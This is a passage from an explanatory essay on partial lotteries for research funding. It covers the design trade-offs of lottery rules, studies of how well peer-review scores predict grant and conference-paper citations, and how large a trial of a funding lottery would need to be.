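With a slope of 2 and four reviewers, the limit is one-half. If one grantmaker scores proposals alone with the same slope, the formula gives 2, which sets no limit because a probability can't change by more than 1. Limiting a lone grantmaker's influence to one-third would require a slope of one-third.

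A gentle slope costs quality because it gives weaker proposals a better chance. In the example, funding the best two proposals would give a combined score of 1.6. The lottery's expected total is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.9, or 1.54, so it gives up 0.06. Goldberg and colleagues call this loss *regret*. For *k* awards among *n* proposals, they proved that it can never exceed

k × (1 − k ÷ n) ÷ (4 × slope)

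Here the limit is 0.125. Halving the slope halves a reviewer's influence and doubles this limit. They also proved that no equally smooth rule can do much better unless the slope is very gentle. For example, when one proposal in ten wins, such a rule could reduce the worst-case loss by at most 10 percent.

The loss is measured in reviewers' scores, so it matters only to the extent that those scores predict good research. Evidence on whether they do belongs to the question of what downsides a draw has in practice.

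The Clipped Linear Lottery can also break the rule that a clearly better proposal should never lose to a worse one. Even if every reviewer agrees that the proposal scoring 0.7 is better than the one scoring 0.4, the lottery funds the weaker one instead a fifth of the time. The funder can avoid breaking the rule by calling one proposal clearly better only when the gap in scores is large (more than 0.5 in this example). Or it can adjust the probabilities to respect the reviewers' ranking, but then it loses the guarantee of smoothness.

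Goldberg and colleagues recommend MERIT for funders who trust the order that review scores imply but not the scores themselves. They recommend the Clipped Linear Lottery for funders who mainly want to limit one review's influence. Those funders have to assume that differences between scores are meaningful, because the rule treats the step from 0.4 to 0.5 as equal to the step from 0.7 to 0.8.

### One point in one review

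Goldberg and colleagues tested how unstable the other designs are on real reviews by changing one review at a time by a single point and recording the largest change in any proposal's chance of selection. They used 353 Swiss grant proposals and the accepted papers from two machine-learning conferences, ICLR 2025 and NeurIPS 2024. In each case they assumed that one in ten would be selected, for a grant or for a conference talk.

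| Reviews | Largest change under MERIT | Largest change under the Swiss procedure |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 (3,710 papers) | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| NeurIPS 2024 (4,034 papers) | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Swiss proposals (353) | 0.47 | 0.92 |

So one point from one reviewer could change a proposal's chance of funding by more than 0.3 in every case. With the Swiss procedure on Swiss proposals, one point was nearly enough to turn a rejection into an award, or the reverse. When the researchers set the Clipped Linear Lottery to give up the same amount of quality, it guaranteed that one point would change the chance by much less.

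The figure of 0.92 probably overstates the influence of real Swiss reviewers. Goldberg and colleagues calculated the intervals by leaving out one reviewer at a time, whereas the Swiss funder uses its statistical model. The Swiss reviews also used a six-point scale, on which one point is a bigger step than on the conferences' ten-point scale. Finally, the Swiss funder had enough money for about 30 percent of these proposals, and when the researchers assumed that a third would win, the largest change fell to 0.52.

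MERIT's results were erratic. With a third of the papers selected, its largest change was 0.001 on the ICLR reviews and 0.85 on the NeurIPS reviews. A funder using MERIT would have trouble predicting how much influence each reviewer would have.

These are the worst cases out of thousands. Most one-point changes probably do very little, because most proposals are not close to an edge. But a reviewer with strong feelings can change a mark by more than one point.

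### One proposal or a whole kind of research

Smoothness mostly protects proposals from small differences in marks, such as those a tired reviewer might cause. A reviewer's taste is a different problem because it can lower the marks of every proposal of a certain kind, year after year.

Suppose 100 proposals compete for 20 awards, and their average scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Four reviewers score each proposal. Twenty of the proposals, whose scores are also spread evenly, use the same method, and with fair reviewers they would win four awards on average. But one reviewer dislikes the method and marks all 20 down, lowering each one's average score by 0.1.

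| Rule | Influence of one of the four reviewers | Influence of someone scoring alone | Average score of winners with fair reviewers | Awards for the disliked method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ranking | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 2.4 |
| Tie-break lottery: 5 outright awards, 15 drawn from 30 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.84 | 2.7 |
| Clipped Linear Lottery, slope 4/3 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 2.9 |
| Threshold lottery, 36 in the pool | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 3.1 |
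| Threshold lottery, 60 in the pool | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 3.5 |
| Clipped Linear Lottery, slope 1/3 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 3.5 |

The steeper Clipped Linear Lottery and the smaller threshold lottery pick winners with the same average score. The Clipped Linear Lottery is much better at limiting how much one of the four reviewers can affect a single proposal (0.33 against 0.56), but the threshold lottery protects the disliked method slightly better (3.1 awards against 2.9).

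This is because marking down a whole group affects proposals at every level. Some fall out of the pool, some lose a guaranteed award, and others get a lower chance where chances fall gradually with score. When scores are evenly spread, the group's total loss depends mainly on the gap between the best and worst chance the rule offers, and little on whether chances fall gradually or in one step. That gap is 1 under a ranking or a tie-break lottery, but one-third in a threshold lottery with 60 proposals in the pool.

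A threshold lottery also does better when one person does all the scoring. With 60 in the pool, it limits a lone grantmaker's influence to one-third, and its winners average 0.70. The Clipped Linear Lottery reaches the same limit only at the gentlest slope in the table, where its winners average 0.64. Its advantage on a panel comes from averaging, which lets one reviewer move a score only part of the way, while a lone grantmaker can move it as far as she likes.

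The table suggests that protecting applicants from one reviewer's taste lowers the winners' scores considerably. The threshold lottery with 60 in the pool recovers about two-thirds of the awards that the disliked method would lose under ordinary ranking, but the winners' average score falls from 0.90 to 0.70. Real scores tend to bunch together, so the numbers would differ from one competition to another.

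### Why draw lots at all?

Goldberg and colleagues also proved a result in 2025 that counts against all of these designs: a funder with a full probability model, which estimates how likely each proposal is to be good given the reviews, does at least as well by picking the best set of winners directly. The funder can use the model to calculate the expected value of every possible set. A draw picks one of those sets at random, so its expected value is an average of theirs and can't be higher than that of the best set.

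If one proposal has an expected value of 6.2 and another 6.0, an even draw between them has an expected value of 6.1, which is 0.1 less than funding the better one. If both have an expected value of 6.0, the draw does as well as choosing either one, but no better. This is true even when the funder is very unsure about the proposals, because the expected values already account for that uncertainty.

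This is awkward for the Swiss funder, because its own model implies that it should simply fund the proposals with the best estimates. The draw probably does little harm, since it chooses only among proposals with similar estimates.

The proof takes the applications as given, but the choice of rule can change who applies and how hard they work on their proposals, as Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024) discuss in *Designing Scientific Grants*. For example, the British Academy's draw seems to have attracted many new applicants. The proof also leaves out possible benefits of a draw that don't depend on which proposals win this year, such as shorter meetings.

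Goldberg and colleagues reply that funders shouldn't trust such a model. Reviewers misjudge the scale in more complicated ways than the usual models allow, and funders can't check the model because they rarely learn the true quality of what they rejected. Economists call this *Knightian uncertainty*, after Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known odds from cases where nobody can state them. A funder in that position might prefer a guaranteed minimum result, and a draw can raise that minimum. In the example with K, L, M and N, the draw raised it from one top proposal to 1.33.

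This reply is reasonable, but it requires the funder to be very pessimistic. MERIT guards equally against every ranking that fits the intervals, even if two intervals barely overlap and the funder is nearly sure which proposal is better. Few people who roughly know the odds would ignore them completely. Goldberg and colleagues accept that a funder with a trustworthy model may choose without a draw.

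The other reply is that the funder wants to limit each person's influence as well as fund good work. Without a draw, every proposal's chance of funding is either 0 or 1, so anyone whose score can change a decision has an influence of 1 over it. Adding reviewers makes such cases rarer, but only a draw can reduce that influence when they happen. Feliciani and colleagues cite a related argument by the political theorist Peter Stone that a draw keeps bad reasons out of a decision, even if nobody can tell which reasons are bad.

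A draw limits a reviewer's influence even when she has good reasons for her scores. If she is right to dislike a method, the threshold lottery with 60 in the pool gives more awards to a method that deserves fewer. If the funder could estimate how often her taste misleads her, it could include that estimate in its model and discount her scores, and the proof would apply again. The case for a draw is therefore strongest when the funder can't make that estimate, or when it would want to limit one person's power even if her judgment were good.

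## Does drawing lots mean funding worse research?

Drawing lots funds worse research on average, but often only slightly worse, because a draw ignores some of what review scores indicate about how a project will turn out. The loss depends on how well the scores predict results (their predictive validity) among the proposals in the lottery pool. Studies of US medical grants and of rejected conference papers both suggest that scores predict citations only weakly. If they predict the real value of research no better, a tie-break lottery loses almost none of the value of the funded work, and a threshold lottery with a large pool loses about an eighth. A draw might make up for this by funding unusual ideas that reviewers undervalue, but only if those ideas get past the screen.

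### What a funder gives up

Suppose a funder can pay for half the proposals in a pool. If the scores were unrelated to quality, funding the top-scoring half would do no better on average than drawing lots. If the scores ranked the proposals perfectly, a draw would on average give half the awards to proposals from the weaker half.

The loss also depends on how much the proposals differ in value, since choosing badly hardly matters when they are about equally good. Research results differ a great deal. Among 137,215 grants the NIH awarded from 1980 to 2008, the median grant led to papers with 116 citations in total, but the average was 291 because a few grants had thousands.

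A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of value follows a bell curve, is a common way to describe such a spread. The standard deviation of that curve, *s*, measures how unequal the proposals are in value. When *s* is 1.5, the best tenth of proposals account for 59 percent of the total value. The NIH citation figures imply an *s* of about 1.4.

Let ρ now stand for the correlation between a proposal's score and the logarithm of its value. (Earlier it stood for agreement between reviewers.) For a funder that can pay for half the pool,

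value from ranking ÷ value from a draw = 2 × Φ(ρ × s)

Φ (phi) is the normal cumulative distribution function. Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve below a point x standard deviations above its middle, so Φ(0) is one-half.

The formula divides the share of total value held by the top-scoring half of proposals by the share a draw would capture. Weighting each proposal by its value shifts the bell curve of scores up by ρ × s standard deviations, so the proposals with above-median scores hold a share Φ(ρ × s) of the value. A draw captures half the value on average, and dividing by one-half gives the 2.

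When *s* is 1.5, ranking yields 12 percent more value than a draw if ρ is 0.1, and 35 percent more if ρ is 0.3. Some AI safety grantmakers believe that a few of their grants do most of the good. If they are right, *s* is large and even weak forecasts are worth having.

The ρ in this formula is the correlation within the pool, which is usually lower than the correlation among all applications because the screen has removed the lowest-scoring proposals. If ρ is 0.3 among all applications, it is only about 0.16 among the top 30 percent.

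The next table uses the same assumptions for a funder that can pay for 15 percent of its applications. Here ρ is the correlation across all the applications.

| Rule | Value lost compared with ranking, ρ = 0.1 | Value lost compared with ranking, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tie-break lottery: top 10% win outright, half of the next 10% win a draw | Under 1% | 1% |
| Threshold lottery among the top 30% | 6% | 16% |
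| Threshold lottery among the top 60% | 13% | 32% |
| Draw among all applications | 20% | 46% |

A threshold lottery lowers the quality of funded research more as its pool grows, but a large pool best protects applicants from one reviewer's taste.

### Do better scores lead to better results?

The best evidence in reviewers' favour comes from the same 137,215 NIH grants. Among grants that one panel scored in the same year, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 20 percent fewer citations. Panels may favour people with strong records who would have done well anyway, so the researchers also controlled for applicants' past publications, earlier grants and employers. A score one standard deviation worse was still associated with 15 percent fewer citations and 14 percent fewer patents. Scores predicted exceptional work even better, with one standard deviation worse associated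 with 22 percent fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1 percent.

*Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* (2015) found weaker evidence that review scores predict success, using 6,873 heart-research grants from one NIH institute. If we pick one grant that led to a highly cited article (in the top tenth for its topic and year) and one that didn't, the successful grant had the better score only 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Researchers call this figure *discrimination* and write it as 0.52. Grants with better scores did produce a slightly larger number of highly cited articles, but they also received more money, and the number of such articles per million dollars was not linked to score.

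*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* reanalyzed the 102,740 grants from the larger set that had a percentile of 20 or better, since the NIH now funds few others. Scores explained only about 1 percent of the variation in citations. Grants at the 2nd percentile or better stood out, but between the 3rd and the 20th the score made little difference. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, the best possible, 17 percent earned no citations.

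The same paper calculates that if scores decided which half of these grants to fund, a grant in the more-cited half would have a 58 percent chance of being funded. That looks too high, because the paper also reports a discrimination of 0.54 between the more-cited and less-cited halves, which implies a chance of about 53 percent.

The optimists and the pessimists found roughly the same weak link between review scores and citations, and they mostly disagree about whether it is impressive. If citations are lognormal, a 15 percent fall in citations for each standard deviation means that ρ × s is about 0.16, so funding the top-ranked half of a pool would yield 13 percent more citations than a draw. A discrimination of 0.54 implies a ρ of about 0.09 and a gain of around 10 percent.

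Other funders' review scores may predict citations better. *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014) found a moderate correlation between scores and citations in a programme that had funded 227 of 2,063 applications.

In 2009, a US economic stimulus law let the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute fund 165 grants that it would normally have rejected for missing its funding cutoff, alongside 458 that had met it. Danthi, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Citation impact of NHLBI R01 grants*, compared the two groups' citations per million dollars, adjusted for subject and year. The median was 2.15 for the extra grants and 2.03 for the regular ones, a difference that chance could easily explain.

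This suggests that the institute lost little by funding projects below the line, but it doesn't show that those projects were equally good. The extra grants were smaller (a median of $1.03 million against $1.87 million) and shorter (3.0 years against 4.9). If the first million dollars of a project usually achieves more than the second, a small grant for a weaker project could match a large grant for a better one. *Project selection in NIH* (2015) compared regular and stimulus-funded projects across the NIH and found that the regular ones were of higher quality.

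### What studies of funded grants leave out

Nearly all of this evidence comes from applications that were funded. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, argue that such studies can't properly test peer review. Both worked at the NIH centre that runs most of the agency's reviews, so they had some interest in defending peer review, but their reasons are good.

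The first is that winners' scores are too similar. Lindner and Nakamura give the example of a test for trainee pilots. Its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with success in training among all applicants, but only 0.18 among the 13 percent with the best scores. The test hadn't become worse. A narrow range of scores lowers this correlation, just as it lowers agreement between reviewers. The range was also narrow among the new NIH grants they examined, 97 percent of which had scores in the top 30 percent.

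This is not always a flaw for a funder considering a lottery, because a funder that plans to draw only among proposals near the funding line needs to know the correlation near that line, even if it is low. But the low correlation among winners does not justify drawing from a much wider pool.

Another problem is that the few winners with poor scores are unusual. NIH staff can fund a proposal ahead of others with better scores, and did so for about 15 percent of the awards. They funded fewer than one in 30 applications between the 35th and 40th percentiles, presumably the ones in which they saw something special. They also negotiated changes with applicants, so the funded project was sometimes better than the one the panel had scored. Both practices make funding proposals with poor scores look less harmful than it is.

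About 1 percent of the 137,215 grants had scores worse than the 50th percentile, and among these, grants with worse scores tended to receive more citations. This is probably because staff funded such proposals only when they had good reason to believe in them. The result is modest evidence that a single grantmaker can find good work that a panel has missed, and a lottery designed to restrain grantmakers would also lose some of that work.

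### Rejected papers and the golden ticket

To learn whether a draw would pick worse proposals, we need to know what happened to the rejected ones. Many rejected grant proposals never become research, but rejected conference papers are already written, and other researchers can cite them.

Wang used this to test the reasoning behind golden tickets, which is that a lone supporter may know something that is lost when the funder averages the scores. The Danish foundation Villum has given each reviewer a golden ticket since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation proposes trials in its budget request for 2027. According to Wang, nobody had compared the results of golden tickets with those of other ways of spending the same money.

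Wang took 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024, leaving out 2020 because the conference used an unusual scoring scale that year. The question was which of these papers the conference should have taken if it had had a few more places. Wang tried budgets equal to 1, 2, 5 and 10 percent of the number of papers accepted each year, and filled the places according to four rules:

- *Panel mean* takes the papers with the highest average score.
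- *Highest score* takes those with the best single review.
- *Score variance* takes those on which reviewers disagreed most, whether the odd one out was a fan or a critic.
- *Single supporter* stands in for the golden ticket. It takes papers with the biggest gap between the best and second-best scores, after adjusting for the average score and the number of reviewers.

Wang then gave each paper a percentile rank from 0 to 100, based on its citations over two years compared with all submissions from the same year. The table shows how many percentile points higher, on average, each rule's picks ranked than papers drawn at random from the rejected ones.

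| Rule | 1% more places | 2% more | 5% more | 10% more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel mean | +10.7 | +8.3 | +7.0 | +6.6 |
| Highest score | +9.2 | +8.2 | +6.1 | +5.6 |
| Score variance | +0.7 | +1.7 | +0.6 | +1.9 |
| Single supporter | +3.8 | +1.5 | −2.5 | −1.1 |

Of the four rules, only the panel mean and the highest score clearly beat the draw, and both did so at every budget. With 10 percent more places, papers chosen by panel mean ranked 7.75 points higher than those with a single supporter (95 percent interval 4.35 to 11.09). The gap was larger, up to 12.15 points, when Wang used fewer years or counted citations for longer.

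The highest score did well mainly because papers with one very good review tend to have good averages. Once Wang adjusted for the average, its advantage over the draw disappeared. Wang also paired papers from the same year that had the same average score and number of reviewers. In each pair, one paper had at least one review score high enough for acceptance and the other had none. In the 698 pairs with citation data, the paper with such a score ranked only 0.17 points higher, which is no clear difference.

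At the largest budget, selecting by score variance did 3.0 points better than the single-supporter rule. This is evidence against golden tickets, because a harsh review raises variance as much as a strongly favorable one. It is only weak evidence for funding controversial work, since selecting by variance did no better than chance overall.

For lotteries, the important comparison is between the panel mean and the draw. The panel mean's advantage of 6.6 points is about a quarter of a standard deviation. Selecting by panel mean had picked only the top 6 or 7 percent of rejected papers, so by a rough calculation the correlation between average scores and citation ranks was about 0.13. This is close to the NIH figures, even though these papers come from a different field and had all been rejected.

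A real partial lottery would probably lose less than 6.6 points, because Wang's draw included hopeless papers that a screen would have removed.

Wang could find no citation record for about 30 percent of the papers. Wang tried three assumptions about them, ranging from all of them ranking last to their doing as well as the average rejected paper. The panel mean still beat the draw by 5.1 to 9.9 points, and the single-supporter rule still did slightly worse than the draw.

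The study is weaker evidence about golden tickets than about high scores. A reviewer with only one ticket has to choose where to use it, and may rely on knowledge that scores don't capture. Funders also want golden tickets to find rare breakthroughs, and a rule can find more of those even if its average results are ordinary. Wang cites a study of ARPA-E, a US energy research agency whose program directors choose projects themselves. The directors tended to fund proposals that divided reviewers, and this did not clearly hurt the projects' short-term performance.

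### Citations and conference papers

Citations are a poor measure of scientific value. Lindner and Nakamura point out that authors often cite whatever supports their argument, and that even papers with more than 1,000 citations can fail to replicate.

If citations are simply a noisy measure of research's value, reviewers predict value better than these studies suggest. Suppose citations have a correlation of 0.5 with true value, and their errors are unrelated to reviewers' errors. A correlation of 0.1 between scores and citations would then mean a correlation of 0.2 between scores and value. With *s* at 1.5, funding the top-ranked half of a pool would yield 24 percent more value than a draw, rather than 12 percent.

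But the errors may well be related, because reviewers and citing authors come from the same field and follow the same fashions. If both overrate a popular method, scores will predict citations but not value, and a draw will lose less value than it appears to. We can't tell from citation data which of these effects is larger.

Wang's results are also hard to interpret because they are in percentiles. A move from the 50th to the 51st percentile counts as much as one from the 98th to the 99th, although the second might be worth a hundred times more. A seven-point advantage could therefore mean a large or small gain in value, depending on whether it comes from the very best papers.

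Reviewers of conference papers can see the studies' findings, so Wang's figures may overstate how well reviewers can judge grant proposals. But authors often improve a rejected paper before publishing it elsewhere, which weakens the link between its original scores and its later citations. Wang's approach has the advantage of comparing only papers that the conference rejected, so the benefits of acceptance can't explain any link between scores and citations.

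### Can a draw protect unusual ideas?

So far we have assumed that reviewers' mistakes are random. If panels systematically underrate original work, funding by rank will keep excluding it, and a draw could improve the funded research.

Some evidence suggests that panels are cautious. According to a review of 105 studies cited by Wang, the clearest effect of grant peer review was a bias against innovative work. In an experiment by Kevin Boudreau and colleagues, proposals scored best when about half of their key terms were new to the literature, and scores fell steeply once more than 70 percent were new.

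The NIH evidence, however, suggests that panels don't shy away from big ideas. Their scores predict the most-cited papers better than they predict ordinary ones. *Project selection in NIH* found that the regular grants had better and more varied results than the stimulus-funded ones, and concluded that the NIH is not too averse to risk. But both findings come only from projects that won funding, so if panels had rejected the boldest proposals, those would be missing from the data.

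The best-known theoretical case for a draw is Avin's *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, which simulates 50 years of research in one field. Every possible project is a point on a map, and the height of the ground there is the project's scientific value. After finishing a project, scientists try to move to the highest point next to it. A finished project loses its value because a discovery counts only once. A major discovery also lowers the ground around it and raises a new hill somewhere else.

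In this model, peer reviewers fund the highest points they can see, but they can see only the area around past projects. On large maps, a lottery produced more total value than peer review because it kept sending scientists to unexplored places. Avin also tried a mixed scheme that spent half the money on the best visible projects and drew lots for the other half among projects out of sight. It outperformed peer review even when reviewers could see twice as far.

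Much of this follows from the assumption that reviewers reject everything unfamiliar. Real reviewers mark unfamiliar work down but sometimes fund it, and Avin accepts that partial vision would be more realistic. Every funded project in the model also succeeds, so there are no cranks or unworkable plans for screening to remove. The simulation shows that a draw can beat cautious reviewers, but not that it would at any particular funder.

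Avin's mixed scheme draws among projects that reviewers can't judge, while existing partial lotteries draw among projects that reviewers have approved. Roumbanis (2023), in *New Arguments for a pure lottery in Research Funding*, objects that a screen will remove unorthodox proposals before the draw, because reviewers tend to see them as low in quality or wrong. As evidence, Roumbanis cites a study of European Research Council grants for early-career researchers, which found a large penalty for risky proposals and linked it partly to the quick first screening.

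The stricter the screen, the more of the penalty remains. Suppose reviewers mark every unusual proposal down by half a standard deviation for no good reason. If ranking funds 15 percent of conventional proposals, an unusual one is 41 percent as likely to be funded as a conventional one. A draw after a screen that passes 30 percent of conventional proposals raises that to 51 percent, and a screen that passes 60 percent raises it to 67 percent. So the objection is largely right about a strict screen, such as New Zealand's, but only partly right about a generous one.

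Roumbanis would abolish the screen, draw among all eligible researchers, and give universities much more money directly. That would remove the penalty. But a draw among all applications lost between 20 and 46 percent of the value in the earlier calculation, and the time saved would have to make up for that loss.

The most direct evidence from a real lottery comes from the Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas programme, which gives €50,000 to €175,000 for risky projects of up to two years. A board first checks that the anonymous proposals are plausible and risky enough, an international jury picks the fundable ones, and a draw decides among those. The consultancy Technopolis compared the programme with the fund's ordinary grants, in an evaluation that Vingre describes in *Funding high-risk research*. In the programme, an applicant's past citations mattered less to the outcome than they did for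 ordinary grants, while signs of novelty and work across disciplines mattered more. The projects' later citations also varied more, and about a quarter of the winners said they had failed to meet their original aims.

A funder of risky research would hope for these results, but they can't all be attributed to the draw. The draw can help novel proposals only by stopping reviewers from ranking them below others in the pool at the last step. The programme also hides applicants' names, asks for risky ideas and tells its reviewers to look for them, any of which could have changed who applied and who reached the pool. A funder could adopt all of those measures without drawing lots.

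## Can a draw show whether a grantmaker's judgment is good?

A draw can show whether a grantmaker's judgment is good only if the grantmaker scores the proposals beforehand and the funder then follows enough of them for long enough. Because winners are drawn at random from the lottery pool, later differences between winners and losers measure the effect of the grants. Testing whether the grantmaker can tell good proposals from bad ones takes more grants than measuring that effect. The first randomised study to follow a grant lottery's winners and losers covered 88 researchers in New Zealand and was inconclusive about whether the grants had helped.

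### Why chance makes a fair comparison

Azoulay and Li (2022), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, imagine a foundation that gives a scientist a grant. Two years later she has trained three graduate students and published ten articles, but the foundation doesn't know what she would have done without the money. Comparing her with rejected applicants doesn't answer this, because the foundation may have rejected them for being weaker scientists. If so, they would have published less anyway, and the comparison will make the grant look more useful than it was.

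Because a draw picks at random among applicants who passed the same screen, its winners and losers are on average equally able and ambitious, even in ways nobody recorded. The statistician Barnett (2016), in *Funding by Lottery*, therefore calls a funding lottery "a perfect randomized trial". Azoulay and Li suggest a threshold lottery because funders don't want to give scarce money to unqualified people. Some people object that this gambles with scientists' careers. Stafford quotes Azoulay's 2012 reply that the current system already does so, only haphazardly.

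Without a draw, a funder can compare applicants just above the funding line with those just below it, since their scores are nearly the same. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* did this for NIH applications from 1980 to 2000. Winning a grant led to about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 percent for standard research grants and 20 percent for postdoctoral fellowships. But this method provides little evidence about applicants far from the line.

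The New Zealand study used the Explorer Grants draw and followed researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as much as losers, with a 95 percent interval from 0.67 to 1.39, and received 1.06 times as many citations (0.79 to 1.43). So the grants could have cut publications by a third or raised them by more than a third. A gain of 7 percent, like the one for standard NIH grants, would have been too small to detect. Philip Clarke, one of the researchers, told HERC, a health economics centre at Oxford, that the results were inconclusive but showed that such a study could be done.

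### Three questions that need different designs

Even a clear result in New Zealand would have shown only whether the money helped, not whether the reviewers had chosen well.

| Question | What the funder does | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Do the grants help? | Draws among proposals that passed the screen | Winners and losers |
| Do the grantmaker's scores forecast results? | Records the scores, then ignores them in the draw | High-scoring and low-scoring winners |
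| Does the screen reject good work? | Funds a few rejected proposals at random | Those projects and winners from the pool |

A funder can use a draw to test a grantmaker's judgment. Suppose she gives each of 60 proposals a probability of success and seals the list, and the funder then draws 30 winners at random. Nine of the 15 winners she rated higher succeed, as do five of the 15 she rated lower. If her ratings were worthless, luck would produce a gap at least this large in her favour about one time in seven, so the result is only weak evidence of good judgment. The people who judge the results must not see her list, and she shouldn't give her favourites extra help. If several grantmakers rate the same 60 proposals, the funder can compare their forecasts directly.

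Without the draw, the funder would see only how the grantmaker's favourites turned out. Most existing evidence on whether scores predict results has this weakness. An exception is *The effect of public funding on research output* (Gush, Jaffe and colleagues, 2015), which followed both funded and unfunded proposals to New Zealand's Marsden Fund and found no systematic evidence that the fund's evaluations predicted success. A threshold lottery tests the grantmaker's judgment better than a tie-break lottery, whose pool covers only a narrow range of scores.

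A grantmaker can also be good at predicting who will succeed but bad at choosing where a grant makes a difference. Suppose the applicants she rates highly succeed 60 percent of the time with a grant and 55 percent without one, while those she rates low succeed 40 percent of the time with a grant and 10 percent without. Her forecasts are right, but a grant adds only 5 percentage points for the applicants she prefers and 30 for the others. The funder can discover this only by tracking both the winners and the losers of the draw in each group.

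Neither of these comparisons shows whether the screen rejected good proposals, because nobody funded the ones it rejected. To find out, the funder would have to fund some of them at random, since choosing the most promising would test somebody's second opinion instead of the screen. Suppose it rejects 200 proposals, funds ten of them at random, and three succeed. The best estimate is that 60 of the 200 would have succeeded if funded, but a 95 percent interval runs from about 13 to 130. If all ten fail, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as one in four.

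A funder can run a cheaper test without changing any awards. In a *shadow experiment*, it decides in the usual way and records what another method would have chosen. *Funder Experiments, Experimental Funders* (Stafford, 2026) describes one in which agency staff predict which proposals are least likely to succeed. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the body that runs Britain's public research councils, is leading participation. The experiment can show whether a quick screen by staff would agree with full review, but not whether both would reject the same good idea.

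### How many proposals it takes

Suppose 50 percent of winners succeed and 30 percent of losers do. The number of proposals needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call the study's *power*. Here n is 7.84 × 0.46 ÷ 0.04, or about 90.

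| Proposals in each group | Chance of detecting 50% against 30% |
|---|---|
| 20 | 26% |
| 40 | 46% |
| 60 | 63% |
| 90 | 80% |
| 120 | 90% |

With 20 proposals in each group, the funder would miss the difference about three times in four. A statistically significant result would overstate the difference, because the observed gap has to reach about 30 points to be significant and the real gap is only 20. Smaller differences need far more proposals, about 350 in each group to tell 30 percent from 40.

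Losers receive no grant money, so the funder can save money by following more losers and funding fewer winners. If one proposal in three wins the draw, following 70 winners and 140 losers gives the same statistical power as following 90 of each. The funder still needs at least about 49 winners, however many losers it follows.

Testing a grantmaker's scores takes more grants because it compares winners with each other. Finding a 20-point gap between high-rated and low-rated projects takes about 180 grants instead of 90. If her scores forecast results only as well as NIH scores forecast citations, with a correlation of around 0.1, detecting that correlation takes about 780 grants. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 takes about 85. A moderately sized trial could therefore identify a very good forecaster, but it couldn't distinguish a slightly useful one from a useless one. To find out whether grants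 help high-rated applicants 20 points more than low-rated ones, the funder would need to follow roughly 700 applicants, including both winners and losers.

Even 30 grants with sealed forecasts give a funder some evidence about a grantmaker's judgment. The funder can revise its view before the results reach statistical significance, but it shouldn't promote or dismiss anyone based on so few grants.

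### Adding up small draws

A funder with 20 winners and 20 losers in each round would reach 90 of each in its fifth round. Five similar funders could together reach that number in one round if they agreed on what counts as success. The Research on Research Institute has planned work on a common set of outcome measures for lotteries, according to Stafford's slides from December 2024.

To combine results from several draws fairly, funders have to compare winners with losers within each round and then average the differences. In New Zealand, three of 17 applications won the draw in 2013, but 11 of 13 won in 2017. By 2019, nearly half of all the losers came from the first round, compared with three of the 37 winners in years with a draw. Counting publications across all rounds together would therefore give the losers several extra years to publish. The 19 awards from 2016 and 2018 can't be used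 in the comparison within rounds, because nobody lost a draw in those years.

Some existing lotteries are large enough to detect differences between winners and losers. The Swiss draws described earlier involved about 250 proposals, about 150 of which won. Pooled, they would have roughly a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 30 and 50 percent, or slightly less if proposals were compared only within each draw. However, the six schemes would need a shared definition of success. At the British Academy, more than 2,000 applications had entered the draw by early 2025, according to the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) in *AFIRE Funders' Forum Event series (2024-2025)*. If a third of those won, the Academy could detect an effect of about 6 percentage points.

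Draws held before peer review are much less useful for this purpose. If only one in five of the people drawn goes on to win a grant, a 20-point benefit from the grant shrinks to 4 points when the funder compares everyone drawn with everyone not drawn. Detecting a difference that small would take more than 2,000 people in each group. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, which studied Germany's Freiraum scheme, measured the process rather than the benefit of a grant, and estimated that it cost 68 percent less than ordinary review.

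### What happens to the losers

Applicants who lose one draw often find money elsewhere. Suppose a project succeeds 50 percent of the time with funding and 20 percent without. If a third of the losers get funding elsewhere, 30 percent of losers succeed. The gap in success rates between winners and losers then falls from 30 points to 20, and the number of proposals needed in each group to detect it rises from 36 to 90. The smaller gap correctly measures what the funder's own grants added, but it understates what research money achieves.

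Losing can also discourage people. *Winning an Early-Career Research Grant Begets More Funding* (Williams 2018) reports that early-career applicants who narrowly missed one grant won half as much grant money over the next eight years as those who narrowly got it, partly because they applied for less. A comparison of winners and losers therefore includes the effect of discouragement as well as the effect of the money.

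The funder therefore has to follow every loser, including those who never apply again. RoRI's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science* describes an analysis in which people first rejected seemed to achieve a higher citation impact than those accepted straight away. But the analysis looked at people who applied again, and rejected applicants are more likely to reapply if their research has gone well in the meantime. Surveys have a similar problem, since losers have little reason to answer. Before the draw, while applicants still hope to win, a funder could ask all of them for permission to track their work.

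Results also take years. Barnett warned in 2016 that the New Zealand study might need at least a decade of data. In *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (2023), Stafford, Rombach and colleagues considered a British trial that would send some fundable health proposals to a committee and others to a lottery, then compare the benefit to patients. It would need 264 funded studies to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a moderate difference. At 180 applications a year, awarding the grants would take 7.3 years, and the final results would arrive in about year 17.

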